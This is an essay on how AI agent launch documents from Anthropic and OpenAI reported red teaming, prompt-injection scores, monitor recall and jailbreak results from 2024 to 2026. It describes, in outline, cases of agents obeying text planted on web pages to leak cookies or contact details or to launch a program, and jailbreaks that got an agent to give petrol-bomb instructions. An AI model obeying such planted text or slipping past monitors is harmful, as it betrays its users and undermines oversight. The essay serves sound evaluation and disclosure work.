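# What AI agent launch documents disclosed about red teaming, 2024 to 2026

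## What a red-teaming disclosure contains and how to read one

An AI agent product is an AI system that a company sells or releases to users and that takes actions itself, such as clicking through web pages, running code or sending messages, whereas a chatbot returns text for a person to act on. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a test version of a model that could operate a computer in October 2024. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed in January 2025 with Operator, which used a web browser on its user's behalf. Definitions of "agent" vary. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 such products, counted a system as an agent if it worked with little human oversight, pursued complex goals by planning, acted on the world through tools and could handle loosely worded instructions.

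Some developers publish a system card at launch, which is their own account of the risks, tests and safeguards of a model or product. An addendum is a shorter card for an updated version. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, treats "model card", "system card" and "safety card" as names for the same kind of document. Many cards have a section on red teaming, which means deliberate attempts by people or programs to make a system fail or get past its safeguards. Red teaming is external when people outside the company do it. Safeguards here include training the model to refuse, monitoring its traffic, asking the user for confirmation, blocking websites and banning accounts.

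Developers had little guidance on what to write in that part. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six well-known exercises and found no standard procedure for reporting them. For half of the exercises, the organisations published no examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found.

### Why an agent is harder to test than a chatbot

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, had a visual browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors, which let an agent read or act in a user's outside accounts, such as Google Drive. Each of these is a surface, a place where the agent reads or acts, and an attack can enter through one surface and do damage through another. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that hostile text could do more harm than in earlier launches because the agent had more tools at once.

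The length of agent tasks adds a second difficulty. In a chatbot test, someone grades the answer to a question. An agent may take dozens of steps, and what it can do depends on its harness, the software around the model that handles prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a model may finish a task in a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions, but never complete it in a simpler one. Similarly, a tester with a crude setup may miss a failure that a patient attacker with better software would trigger.

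Attacks can also come through the material an agent reads. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current agents combine the developer's trusted instructions and the task data into one input, without firmly separating them. An attacker can put instructions in an email, file or web page that looks like ordinary data, and the agent may follow them. A chatbot that works only within the conversation is much less exposed to this kind of attack.

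Connected accounts make an agent's failures more harmful and also make the agent harder to test, because a test on a real account could do real damage, such as deleting someone's email. For Operator, outside testers sometimes built mock websites, databases and emails instead, and OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) acknowledges that their findings might therefore miss the worst real-world risks. Many products also run one company's software on another company's model, and the AI Agent Index found that no single firm then bears clear responsibility for testing the whole product.

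### What kind of test it was

For Operator, OpenAI sorted the dangers by whether the user, the model or the website was "misaligned". Misuse is when a user asks for something dangerous or forbidden, such as buying controlled chemicals. A mistake is an error by the model, such as sending an email to the wrong person. In prompt injection, text planted in a hostile website, email or file makes the agent act against its user's wishes. These dangers need different safeguards. A ban can stop an abusive user, but not someone who plants text on a web page and has no account to lose. So a good result on misuse is no evidence about prompt injection, and a card can cover one thoroughly but barely mention the other.

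Capability tests and safeguard tests are also easy to confuse. To find out what a model could do at its worst, developers often test a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. If that version cannot carry out a dangerous task, the finding is reassuring whatever the safeguards are, but it is no evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes experts who probe a helpful-only model to judge its abilities from red teamers, who stress-test specific safeguards. Conversely, McCaslin and colleagues warn that developers who report capability results only from a safeguarded model make it look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypassed its refusals.

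Safeguard tests are either model-only or full-stack. A model-only test measures the model's behaviour without the product's monitors and other protections, while a full-stack test includes them. OpenAI labelled one set of ChatGPT agent's prompt injection scores as covering "only the model's behavior, not our full end-to-end stack". This label is useful because a middling model-only score may understate how well the product protects its users. A monitor might catch what the model lets through, but the score doesn't show whether it does. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues that red teaming should prioritise the whole system, since that is what people use.

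Full-stack testing has practical problems, though. If a company bans its own red teamers every time they try an attack, they have to keep making new accounts. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose testing account bans separately and adding the time a ban would delay an attacker to the main result. They then have to assume explicitly that the safeguards in the test were no stronger than those in the released product. Most readers of a card have to assume the same without being able to check it.

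### Eight questions for any disclosure

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues drew up a bank of dozens of questions, ranging from the version of the model to who would be accountable for repairs. Eight of these cover most of what a reader needs for agent launches.

1. Who tested? Employees, contractors, security firms, government institutes and competition entrants bring different skills and motives. Clymer and colleagues rest part of their argument on red teamers being more competent, on average, than the novices they stand in for.
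2. How much effort did they spend? Hours, people, attempts and money all count.
3. What access did they have? A tester who can read the monitors' reasoning or the company's policy text has a better chance of finding holes than one who sees only the public interface.
4. Which configuration did they attack? That means the exact combination of model version, tools, connected accounts, permissions and safeguards. The people running a test can get this wrong. In July 2026 the testing firm Irregular notified OpenAI that a setup error had let models reach the public internet during hacking exercises, although their instructions had ruled out internet access, as OpenAI later reported.
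5. What did the exercise leave out? A browser test may have skipped the mailbox, or an English test every other language.
6. What did the testers find, and what did the developer fix?
7. Did anyone retest the fixed version? A patch may stop the exact attack that a tester reported and miss its near relatives.
8. What did the developer conclude? The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, advises developers to state first what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, so that there is something to hold the conclusion against.

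The fifth question concerns the instructions given to testers, which can limit what they find without the developer noticing. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and argue that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks, changing only the instructions and keeping the attacking model and its method fixed. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples and less often when they explicitly defined the harm. Because the attackers were AI models, the size of the effect on human testers is uncertain. Still, a report that testers found nothing in a category is weaker evidence that the harm is absent if nobody asked them to look for it.

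Companies run some tests they never describe, so when a card leaves any of the eight questions unanswered, outsiders can't tell from the card whether the test took place.

The eighth question needs its own standard. A scoped conclusion is a claim about safeguards that names the configuration, attackers and harms tested and does not go beyond them. Here is an invented example: "In 40 hours with the 3 June version, browser on and no mailbox connected, two outside testers found no web page that made the agent upload a user's file." An unscoped claim from the same invented test would be "Red teaming confirmed that the agent protects users' data." That claim may be true, but the test cannot support it, because the testers never connected a mailbox, tried only one kind of theft and stopped after 40 hours. Similarly, OpenAI says in its playbook that a safeguard test that leaves out the strongest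 attack a real adversary could mount may support only "a narrower claim about resistance to simpler prompting".

### How little a small clean test can show

Cards sometimes report that an agent passed every trial in a small set. OpenAI reported this for two manual tests of ChatGPT agent, which passed 8 of 8 trials in one and 10 of 10 in the other. With so few trials, it is unclear how much these results should reassure readers.

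Suppose that the agent fails each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. Now look for the failure rate at which a clean run would come up only 5% of the time, by setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Medical statisticians use the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a bad reaction, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for that purpose. If an agent passes all 8 of its trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 31%, and if it passes all 10 of 10, the bound is about 26%. An agent that failed nearly a third of the time would still pass eight trials in a row one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but eight trials are too few to distinguish these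 cases.

| Trials, with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Above about 30 trials, 3 divided by n is a close enough approximation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using it, and also asking two questions about any report of "no events", namely how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many people they followed and for how long. Both questions apply to agents almost unchanged.

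Even the 31% bound may be too low. It assumes the trials are independent, and eight versions of one shopping task are closer to one trial than to eight. The larger problem is that the bound applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. A drug trial can sample from the patients who will later take the drug, but attackers can use methods unlike those tested and will look for whatever the testers missed.

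CAISI's experiments with an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much the measured success rate can depend on the choice of attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI staff then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and scored them on separate tasks. CAISI reported that the best of these succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. A confidence interval around the 11% would not have revealed this gap, because it would not have accounted for the uncertainty from the choice of attacks.

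### Attempt budgets and units of effort

The figure in those results is an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reached the goal. It means little without the attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker had before the scenario was scored. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 1% success rate if the attacker gets one try, but a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99^392). The number 392 comes from a comparison that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes. The inventors of one attack had reported 89% success for it and 31% for a rival method, but they counted the best of 392 responses to each request for their own attack and only one response for the rival.

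CAISI tried five agent-hijacking tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every task had the same 57% chance, 25 independent attempts would have brought the rate to nearly 100%. The average reached only 80% because some tasks succeeded far less often than others. Downloading and running a malicious program was among the tasks that succeeded often. A single average can therefore hide the result for the task a user cares about most.

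Given enough attempts, an attack will eventually succeed, so the question is how long it takes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, but much more often against some than others. The statement "testers found a successful attack" would be true of all 13, so it wouldn't help a reader decide which model to trust with a mailbox.

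Developers also report effort in units that can't be converted into one another. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI counted people and submissions for one campaign, hours for an outside firm, and rounds of attack and repair for a government institute. One specialist with forty hours might spend 35 of them building a single deep attack, while forty people with an hour each will cover more ground, though most will probably stop at whatever breaks first. Feffer and colleagues found in their 2024 review that some testers who were short of time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. Submission counts include only what testers chose to send in, and nobody can calculate a success rate without the failed attempts.

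Red-teaming exercises also vary widely in length, from thirty minutes to two weeks among those that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2026. Clymer and colleagues suggest a better record, a curve for each red teamer that plots harmful requests fulfilled against time spent getting past the safeguards. A reader could see from it whether the testers had stopped finding holes or were still finding them when the money ran out. The curve would also climb steeply once a tester found a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets past a model's refusals across many forbidden requests.

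### Why developers hold details back

The most familiar reason for withholding details is that they help attackers. OpenAI left specific attacks and repairs out of the ChatGPT agent card to avoid "providing a roadmap for future attackers", and kept a fuller report on its biological safeguards internal. This reasoning is plainly right for attacks that still work. It has some force even for attacks the developer has fixed, because they may still work on another company's agent. In the competition data, CAISI and its partners found that attacks built against more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones.

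Confidentiality is the second reason. Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI, and the contract excerpts it published in 2025 treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require the company's written approval before publication. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI answered that it has the final say on what goes into its system cards. Some of this is reasonable, because early access exposes trade secrets and a review can catch errors, but it also gives the tested company influence over the report. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed that it had removed a reference to an earlier draft of an OpenAI paper at the company's request, and said that its conclusions had not changed.

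A developer can also object that readers will compare rates that were measured differently. Someone will set its 10% success rate from a hundred determined tries beside a rival's 2% from one try. Judging errors make this worse. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems are equally vulnerable, at 50%, but an imperfect automatic judge scores one at 46% and the other at 60%. The worry is sound, but it is a reason to publish more, because a rate is much harder to misuse when the developer also reports the budget, attack set and scoring method.

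Answering most of the eight questions has none of these drawbacks, or only minor ones. Without publishing a working attack, a developer can give the number and background of the testers, their hours and attempts, the dates, the model version, the tools and safeguards that were on, how many problems the testers found, how many the company fixed, and whether anyone tested again. In their 2026 paper, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing sensitive instructions to testers by features such as length, subject and use of examples.

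The list of exclusions is awkward to publish because a warning to customers, such as "nobody tested the calendar connector", also gives attackers a hint. When details are too risky to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the card. UK AISI similarly sees value in letting outsiders criticise the full justification and publishing a redacted version for everyone else.

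## October 2024 to May 2025: Anthropic's first computer-use documents

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a new feature, computer use, in public beta for developers. It let the model operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard. Anthropic published three documents with the launch: an announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024); a post on the research, *Developing a computer use model*; and a safety document, *Model Card Addendum*.

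Computer use works in a loop. A developer's software sends Claude a task and a screenshot. The model counts how many pixels the cursor must move and returns a command, such as a click. The software carries out the command and sends the next screenshot. On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* that users had to provide the computer themselves, although Anthropic offered a demonstration kit with a ready-made Linux desktop.

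Each customer decided which files, accounts and websites the agent could reach, so no test before launch could have covered every combination. Neither the post nor the addendum describes the combinations Anthropic's testers tried.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its red teaming

For computer use, Anthropic reported "rigorous first party and independent third party multimodal red-teaming exercises", meaning that Anthropic and an outside party ran tests involving images as well as text. Anthropic did not name the outside party. Elsewhere in the addendum it named three outside organisations that had tested or assessed the model, the US and UK AI safety institutes and METR, but it did not connect them with the computer-use exercises. The addendum also omits the number of testers, their hours and attempts, the software they tested the agent on, and the safeguards that were active.

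Anthropic disclosed a little more about findings. Its Trust & Safety staff identified four ways people might abuse the feature: creating accounts or distributing content in bulk, getting past age checks, and filling in forms abusively. They judged none of these risks imminent. But Anthropic did not report whether Claude had completed any such task in testing, or how often it had refused, so readers can't tell whether the risks seemed remote because Claude declined to help or because it performed the tasks too poorly to be useful.

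The model's limited skill probably played some part. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, it succeeded 14.9% of the time, or 22% with a better prompt and more steps, against about 72% for people. In its post on the research, Anthropic also argued that computer use was not yet advanced enough to add much to the risk of election abuse. That's a fair reason to release a beta, but it holds only while the model is weak, and Anthropic expected rapid improvement.

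The misuse results in the addendum came from chat prompts, so they don't show how the model responds to a harmful request to carry out a task on a live desktop. The upgraded model refused 89.2% of toxic prompts in one dataset, down from 96.4% for its predecessor, while its refusals of harmless prompts fell from 11.0% to 5.3%. A broader red-teaming exercise covered fourteen policy areas in six languages and found harm rates similar to or slightly lower than the predecessor's.

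Anthropic said the purpose of the computer-use exercises was "to ensure alignment with our Usage Policy". Red teaming can find policy violations, but it can't ensure that there are none. Anthropic also didn't say which configuration was tested, who the attackers were or how much effort they made, so its claim has no stated scope.

### The ASL-2 conclusion and the prompt injection warning

Anthropic's main safety conclusion was of a different kind. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which determines how strong its safeguards and security must be, given the catastrophic harm it might enable. Anthropic concluded that the upgraded model remained at ASL-2, the level that applied to its existing models, and gave a reason for each of three dangers:

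- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the ability to click through a desktop adds little unless the model also has the dangerous knowledge and skills, which Anthropic tested separately.
- For hacking, computer use might help novices run scripts, but people who need that much help probably lack the other knowledge that an extreme attack requires.
- For autonomy, the worrying skill is software engineering, and a model doesn't need to see a screen to write code.

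Anthropic's ASL-2 conclusion is reasonably well scoped. Anthropic limited it to the current level of capability, called its reasoning preliminary and promised to revisit it. But ASL-2 is not a general safety rating. The conclusion concerns the model's capabilities, not its safeguards, so it isn't evidence that the agent would resist a hostile web page.

Anthropic handled prompt injection separately, and the addendum's account of it is confusing. It defines prompt injection as an attack in which "a malicious user" feeds instructions to the model, and Anthropic reported that the model had improved at recognising hostile prompts from users. Computer use created a different problem, in which the user is innocent and the hostile text is on the screen. Anthropic built internal test sets of injection attacks and trained the model on hostile interactions, but it published no scores from the test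 sets.

The plainest warning was in a caution box in the developer documentation, which Willison quoted. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude would sometimes follow commands in web pages or images even when they conflicted with the user's instructions. Willison later added a link to a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which a plain request on a web page got the agent to download and launch a program. The demonstration was consistent with Anthropic's warning, but it also showed how little effort an attack took. Readers could not have learned that from the warning, which gave no success rate.

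In the addendum, Anthropic advised developers to run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the real one), limit its access to sensitive data, restrict it to the websites it needed and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks. These precautions limit the damage when an attack succeeds, but only the website limit makes success less likely, by keeping the agent away from some hostile pages. They also make the agent less useful, since an agent that handles someone's email needs access to it.

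Anthropic defended the early release by arguing that it was better to face the safety problems of computer use now than to add the feature later to a model capable of catastrophic harm. I see no flaw in that argument as far as catastrophic risk goes.

 It is weaker for prompt injection, where the stakes depend on the accounts a customer connects, whatever the model's ASL.

### What the US and UK institutes tested

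The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which later became CAISI, and UK AISI tested the upgraded model before its release. Their joint report of November 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

In many of these tests, the model acted as an agent by issuing text commands in a Linux environment. It had a command line, a Python interpreter, file-editing tools and, for hacking tasks, software for reverse-engineering compiled programs. It also answered questions about images of figures and tables from biology papers. The institutes described no test in which the model controlled a desktop from screenshots, so their findings concern the underlying model and not the new computer-use feature. The institutes mentioned graphical interfaces only as an idea for future biology tests.

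The safeguards performed poorly. UK AISI used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that an agent carries out with simulated tools, such as an imitation web search. One simple, reusable attack raised the agent's compliance rate from 12.9% to 84.4%. On a set of harmful questions, an attack UK AISI had developed against the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked on 78% of them on the first try and 98% within five tries. US AISI also got past the safeguards in most cases, using variants of publicly known attacks. These tests all covered misuse, not prompt injection. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

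US AISI and UK AISI warned against taking the results as evidence of whether the system was safe or fit for release. They had access to a pre-deployment version for a limited period, and they expected real users to find better ways around the safeguards. They did not assess protections outside the model, such as account bans. NIST, the US standards agency that housed US AISI, also called the findings preliminary in a shorter summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

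The institutes disclosed far more about their methods than Anthropic had. They listed the agents' tools and, for many tests, the number of attempts. US AISI, for example, allowed ten attempts at each hacking task and up to 100 messages per attempt. UK AISI staff checked at least 80 of the automatic judge's verdicts for most combinations of model, dataset and attack. But the institutes did not disclose how many people took part or how long they had access, and UK AISI withheld its biology findings.

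The two government institutes shared initial findings with Anthropic before launch, but the addendum mentions only that the testing took place. Readers had to wait until four weeks after launch to learn that both institutes had broken the model's safeguards. This doesn't undermine the ASL-2 conclusion, which didn't rely on the safeguards, but it makes the general assurance about the Usage Policy look weaker.

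### What an outsider could establish

The 2024 AI Agent Index's entry on this model, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, is a useful record of what careful outsiders could establish. It has separate fields for who did the external red teaming, what they covered and what they found.

| Field | Index entry | What the underlying documents add |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | US AISI, UK AISI and METR | Anthropic also mentioned unnamed third-party red teamers for computer use |
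| Scope, scale, access and methods | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | These are the institutes' areas, tested without screen control; the addendum has no account of METR's work |
| Findings | Results, but no statement on safety or fitness for release | Both institutes got past the model's safeguards in most cases |
| Guardrails | Unknown | Anthropic described classifiers to flag misuse, and monitoring of election-related requests |

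The personnel field is accurate but leaves out the unnamed red teamers, perhaps because there was no name to enter. The scope field is more misleading. It describes a system that uses a computer "just from screenshots", then lists external tests that never used that ability, so a quick reader would assume that the tests covered the product. The field also has no hours or staff numbers, but the Index could only have recorded them if someone had published them.

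The "Unknown" under guardrails is harder to explain, because Anthropic had described its classifiers in the launch post. The Index researchers may have overlooked the passage or wanted more detail than it offered. An "Unknown" in an outside survey does not always mean that the developer disclosed nothing.

### From 176 tasks to about 600 scenarios

Anthropic published its first success rates for prompt injection against computer use in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* in February 2025. It built 176 tasks involving coding, web browsing and workflows such as email, each with an attack planted in what the model would see. In one example, the agent clicked away from a hostile pop-up and continued its task. In another, it followed a web page's instructions and pasted the user's private cookie, a small file that can keep someone logged in, into the attacker's site.

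The model resisted 74% of the attacks without mitigations and 88% with them. Across 176 tasks, roughly 46 attacks succeeded without mitigations and 21 with them. The mitigations included extra training and classifiers that stop the agent when they detect an attack. Anthropic also reported a false positive rate of 0.5%, which matters because a classifier that stopped every session would block all attacks but make the product useless.

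Anthropic published its *System Card* (2025) for two new models in May 2025. The company had expanded the test set to about 600 scenarios, and this time it gave no false positive rate.

| Model | Attacks resisted without safeguards | Attacks resisted with safeguards | Reduction in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 88% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% | 89% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 86% | 55% |

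The last column is calculated from the other two. For Opus 4, successful attacks fell from 29% to 11%, a reduction of about 62%. The safeguards clearly helped, but it's uncertain which ones caused the improvement. Anthropic listed both special training and detection systems among the defences, but did not specify whether the "without safeguards" models had already received the training. If they had, the first column shows how the trained model performed alone, and the improvement came from the detectors.

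The figures in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet row are identical to those in the February card, which came from the original 176 tasks. The later card doesn't specify whether Anthropic reran the model on the expanded set. Getting the same two percentages on a set more than three times as large would be something of a coincidence, so it seems more likely that Anthropic carried over the old results. If so, the table compares results from different sets of tasks.

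Even if all three models were given the same test, the differences between their scores are small. If the scenarios are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points for a score near 71% on 600 scenarios, and over 6 for a score near 74% on 176 tasks. The table therefore can't establish that Opus 4 was worse than its predecessor without safeguards or better with them. In the same card, Anthropic published margins of error for its chat refusal tests but not for these scores.

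Both cards contain less about misuse of computer use. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude had become more willing to continue with suspicious requests and sometimes looked for legitimate motives behind malicious ones, and in May it reported a similar pattern. Its testers based some scenarios on real abuse from earlier deployments, but neither card gives a success rate for these tests. The May card does give scores for malicious coding requests. The new models scored 88% and 90% without safeguards and close to 100% with them. Those scores average clearly forbidden requests with borderline and harmless ones, so a model could lose points either by failing to refuse or by refusing acceptable work.

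The February card mentions third-party red teaming of computer use, again without naming the testers or saying how many hours they spent. The May card's section on agent safety mentions no outside testers, so it is unclear whether any took part. Anthropic released Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3, but the added safeguards focused on biological weapons, so the higher level is not evidence of better resistance to prompt injection.

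### Is one attack in ten acceptable?

In *System Card*, his commentary on the May document, Willison (2025) called it "really bad" that about one attack in ten still got through. He argued that in application security, even blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade. Attackers with a 1% success rate can still get through by trying repeatedly, and planting text on 100 web pages costs very little.

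Willison's post records no reply from Anthropic. Anthropic came closest to a defence in the February card, where it explained that it had deliberately made the test set very challenging and that many of the attacks did not yet exist in the wild. On that view, the chance of an ordinary browsing session going wrong was probably far below 11% for most users in 2025.

The 11% figure addresses a worry about average users better than it addresses Willison's concern. It is a share of scenarios, so about 66 of the 600 attacks worked on Opus 4 with its safeguards on. An attacker who finds one of those 66 can keep using it until Anthropic blocks it. Neither card discloses how many attempts each scenario allowed, or whether the attackers could adjust their text after the safeguards blocked it.

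## January to May 2025: OpenAI's Operator and its two later versions

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview, at first only for US subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. Unlike Anthropic's computer use, Operator worked in a Chrome browser that OpenAI hosted, as Willison (2025) pointed out on launch day, so OpenAI could test something much closer to what its customers would use. OpenAI also disclosed much more about its red teaming than Anthropic had. It released a version for developers to build into their own software in March and switched Operator to a new model in May, but it published much less about the red teaming of these later versions.

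### Two rounds of red teaming

Staff from OpenAI's safety, security and product teams first attacked a version of Operator with no mitigations, with instructions to step in before it caused real harm. OpenAI used their findings to add "initial safety mitigations", then gave access to external testers in twenty countries who between them were fluent in two dozen languages. The external testers' job was to get around the safeguards using methods such as prompt injection and jailbreaks. OpenAI credited 48 people by name, along with two organisations, Scale AI and Lysios.

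Readers can use the testers' names to look up their expertise. But OpenAI did not disclose how many hours the 48 testers worked, how many attacks they tried or how often the attacks succeeded. It also listed the testers' languages without giving prompt injection results by language.

The external testers attacked a version partway between the unprotected model and the released product. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published two months before Operator's release, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) wrote that testing a model with partial mitigations helps the developer build the rest. But they warned that such a version "will not represent the safety profile" of the model that users get. They also suggested that developers disclose which versions people tested and when. OpenAI disclosed neither for Operator's external round,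 and it didn't specify what the initial mitigations were.

There may have been no single version to name. ControlPlane, a security company that employs one of the 48 testers, published a short case study, *Red Teaming GPT-4o, Operator, o3-mini, and Deep Research*. According to the case study, testing began on live snapshots of the models and changed as OpenAI adapted the safeguards. That's a sensible way to find and fix problems, but it makes the external round evidence that outsiders found weaknesses and OpenAI responded, not that the released product withstood their attacks. OpenAI did not report whether the testers attacked the final version.

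OpenAI's testers avoided real harm, sometimes by using mock websites, so their findings might miss the worst cases. OpenAI gave this limitation as a reason for releasing Operator to a small group whose use it could monitor closely. That was an especially good way to handle it, since few developers let a gap in testing visibly affect a launch decision. A small release limits how many people an unforeseen attack can hurt and gives the company a chance to spot it early, but it doesn't protect the individual subscriber, who might log Operator in to a real mailbox on the first day.

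### What 31 scenarios can measure

OpenAI measured susceptibility to prompt injection with 31 automatically scored scenarios. In each one, some earlier version of the model had followed the planted instructions at least once. The model was susceptible in 62% of cases with no mitigations and 47% with defensive prompting alone. The final model was susceptible in 23%.

The drop from 62% to 23% is too large to be chance, but the 23% is imprecise. It corresponds to about 7 of the 31 scenarios, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 40%. The other percentages do not match a whole number of scenarios, so OpenAI may have averaged several runs of each. Extra runs would reduce the noise from the model's randomness, but not the uncertainty from having only 31 scenarios.

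That interval also depends on the scenarios being a random sample of the attacks Operator would face, which they were not. Software engineers would call this a regression test, which is a good way to check whether old bugs have come back. It is a poor guide to how well new attacks will work, because the developers knew about the old ones while they were building the defences. OpenAI did not disclose whether it kept any of the 31 scenarios out of training.

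The selection of scenarios could also have made Operator look worse than it was. Every scenario had succeeded against some version of the model, so the set may be harder than the attacks an average criminal would try first. OpenAI also noted that not every case was a real concern. The 23% could therefore be too high for crude attacks and much too low for new ones designed for Operator.

The hijacking experiments that CAISI had published six days before the launch show how wide that gap can be. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks far better than its predecessor, so a test made of old attacks would have shown solid progress. But attacks designed for the new model usually succeeded. They were developed in one simulated office environment and also worked in three other environments. CAISI concluded that each new system should be tested with attacks optimised against it. OpenAI's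 external testers presumably did some of this, but OpenAI published no success rate for their work, and its prompt injection rates all come from fixed sets.

### The monitor's 99%

Operator's second defence was a monitor, a separate model that checks the screen and pauses the task if it detects a possible prompt injection. OpenAI tested it on 77 attempts taken from red-teaming sessions. The monitor caught all but one, a recall of 99%. The one it missed was a borderline example that had not worked on Operator.

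The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. If false alarms were spread evenly, a task involving 30 screens would have about a 10% chance of a needless pause. Willison later added an example of the monitor stopping a harmless task because of the caption on a meme the user was making. False alarms are a safety problem as well as a nuisance, since people who see many of them may start dismissing all alarms.

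OpenAI said that after discoveries in one red-teaming session, it raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day, which it cited as evidence of speed. The one-day repair is impressive, but the 79% may be more informative. If both figures refer to the same 77 attempts, the monitor missed about 16 before the update and one afterwards. The 99% would then measure its performance on attacks OpenAI had just adjusted it to catch, while the 79% is closer to its performance on new attacks. Even the 79% might overstate that performance, because the set probably contained older attacks the monitor already recognised.

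The usual remedy is to adjust the monitor using some of the attacks and score it on the rest. OpenAI did not report doing this, so a reader can't tell whether the monitor could recognise a type of attack or only the examples used to adjust it.

### Were all known cases mitigated?

OpenAI concluded that "all known cases were mitigated", but said it would keep watching prompt injection closely. That conclusion seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that the final model still failed 23% of the known scenarios.

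The two are consistent only if "mitigated" includes attacks that another safeguard covered or whose results OpenAI considered tolerable. After a manual review, OpenAI judged that just one of the remaining cases was truly concerning. The monitor caught that one, and it was also covered by watch mode, which pauses Operator on sensitive sites unless the user is looking. OpenAI did not describe the other six or so cases or explain how it decided that they were harmless, so readers cannot check that judgment.

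The word "known" also limits the claim, and OpenAI wrote in the same card that it expected attackers to invent new injections and jailbreaks. As a scoped conclusion, that's respectable, but the card lacks a score for the whole product. The 23% figure excludes the monitor, and the 99% figure doesn't cover how the model behaves when the monitor misses something. Readers can't combine the two figures, because the tests used different attacks and a prompt that fools the model may also tend to fool the monitor.

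OpenAI's launch post, *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), reported that the model recognised "all but one case from an early internal red-teaming session". InfoQ (2025) shortened this to a claim that the mitigation had worked in "all but one case", leaving out that the cases came from a single early session run by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI made this mistake easy by including the flattering figure in the launch post but not the 23%.

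The misuse tests also relied on old attacks. Operator gave no unsafe answers to jailbreaks collected from ChatGPT's traffic or from earlier human red teaming. Soon after launch, Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, got it to provide instructions for a petrol bomb and to research poisons, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported on his blog, thezvi. Operator had already done worse on a harder test, scoring 0.66 out of 1 on StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark that OpenAI scored using only the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each request. Mowshowitz still agreed with OpenAI that the risks of Operator as it then stood were acceptable, but he judged that its defence against prompt injection was not yet robust.

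### What happened after launch

Willison quoted OpenAI's list of prompt injection defences on launch day and added "Color me skeptical". He expected all kinds of new attacks to succeed once the rest of the world began exploring the product. In mid-February, Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* that text on a web page could get Operator to collect a user's private contact details from a site where the user was logged in and pass them to an attacker. The attack worked on several websites.

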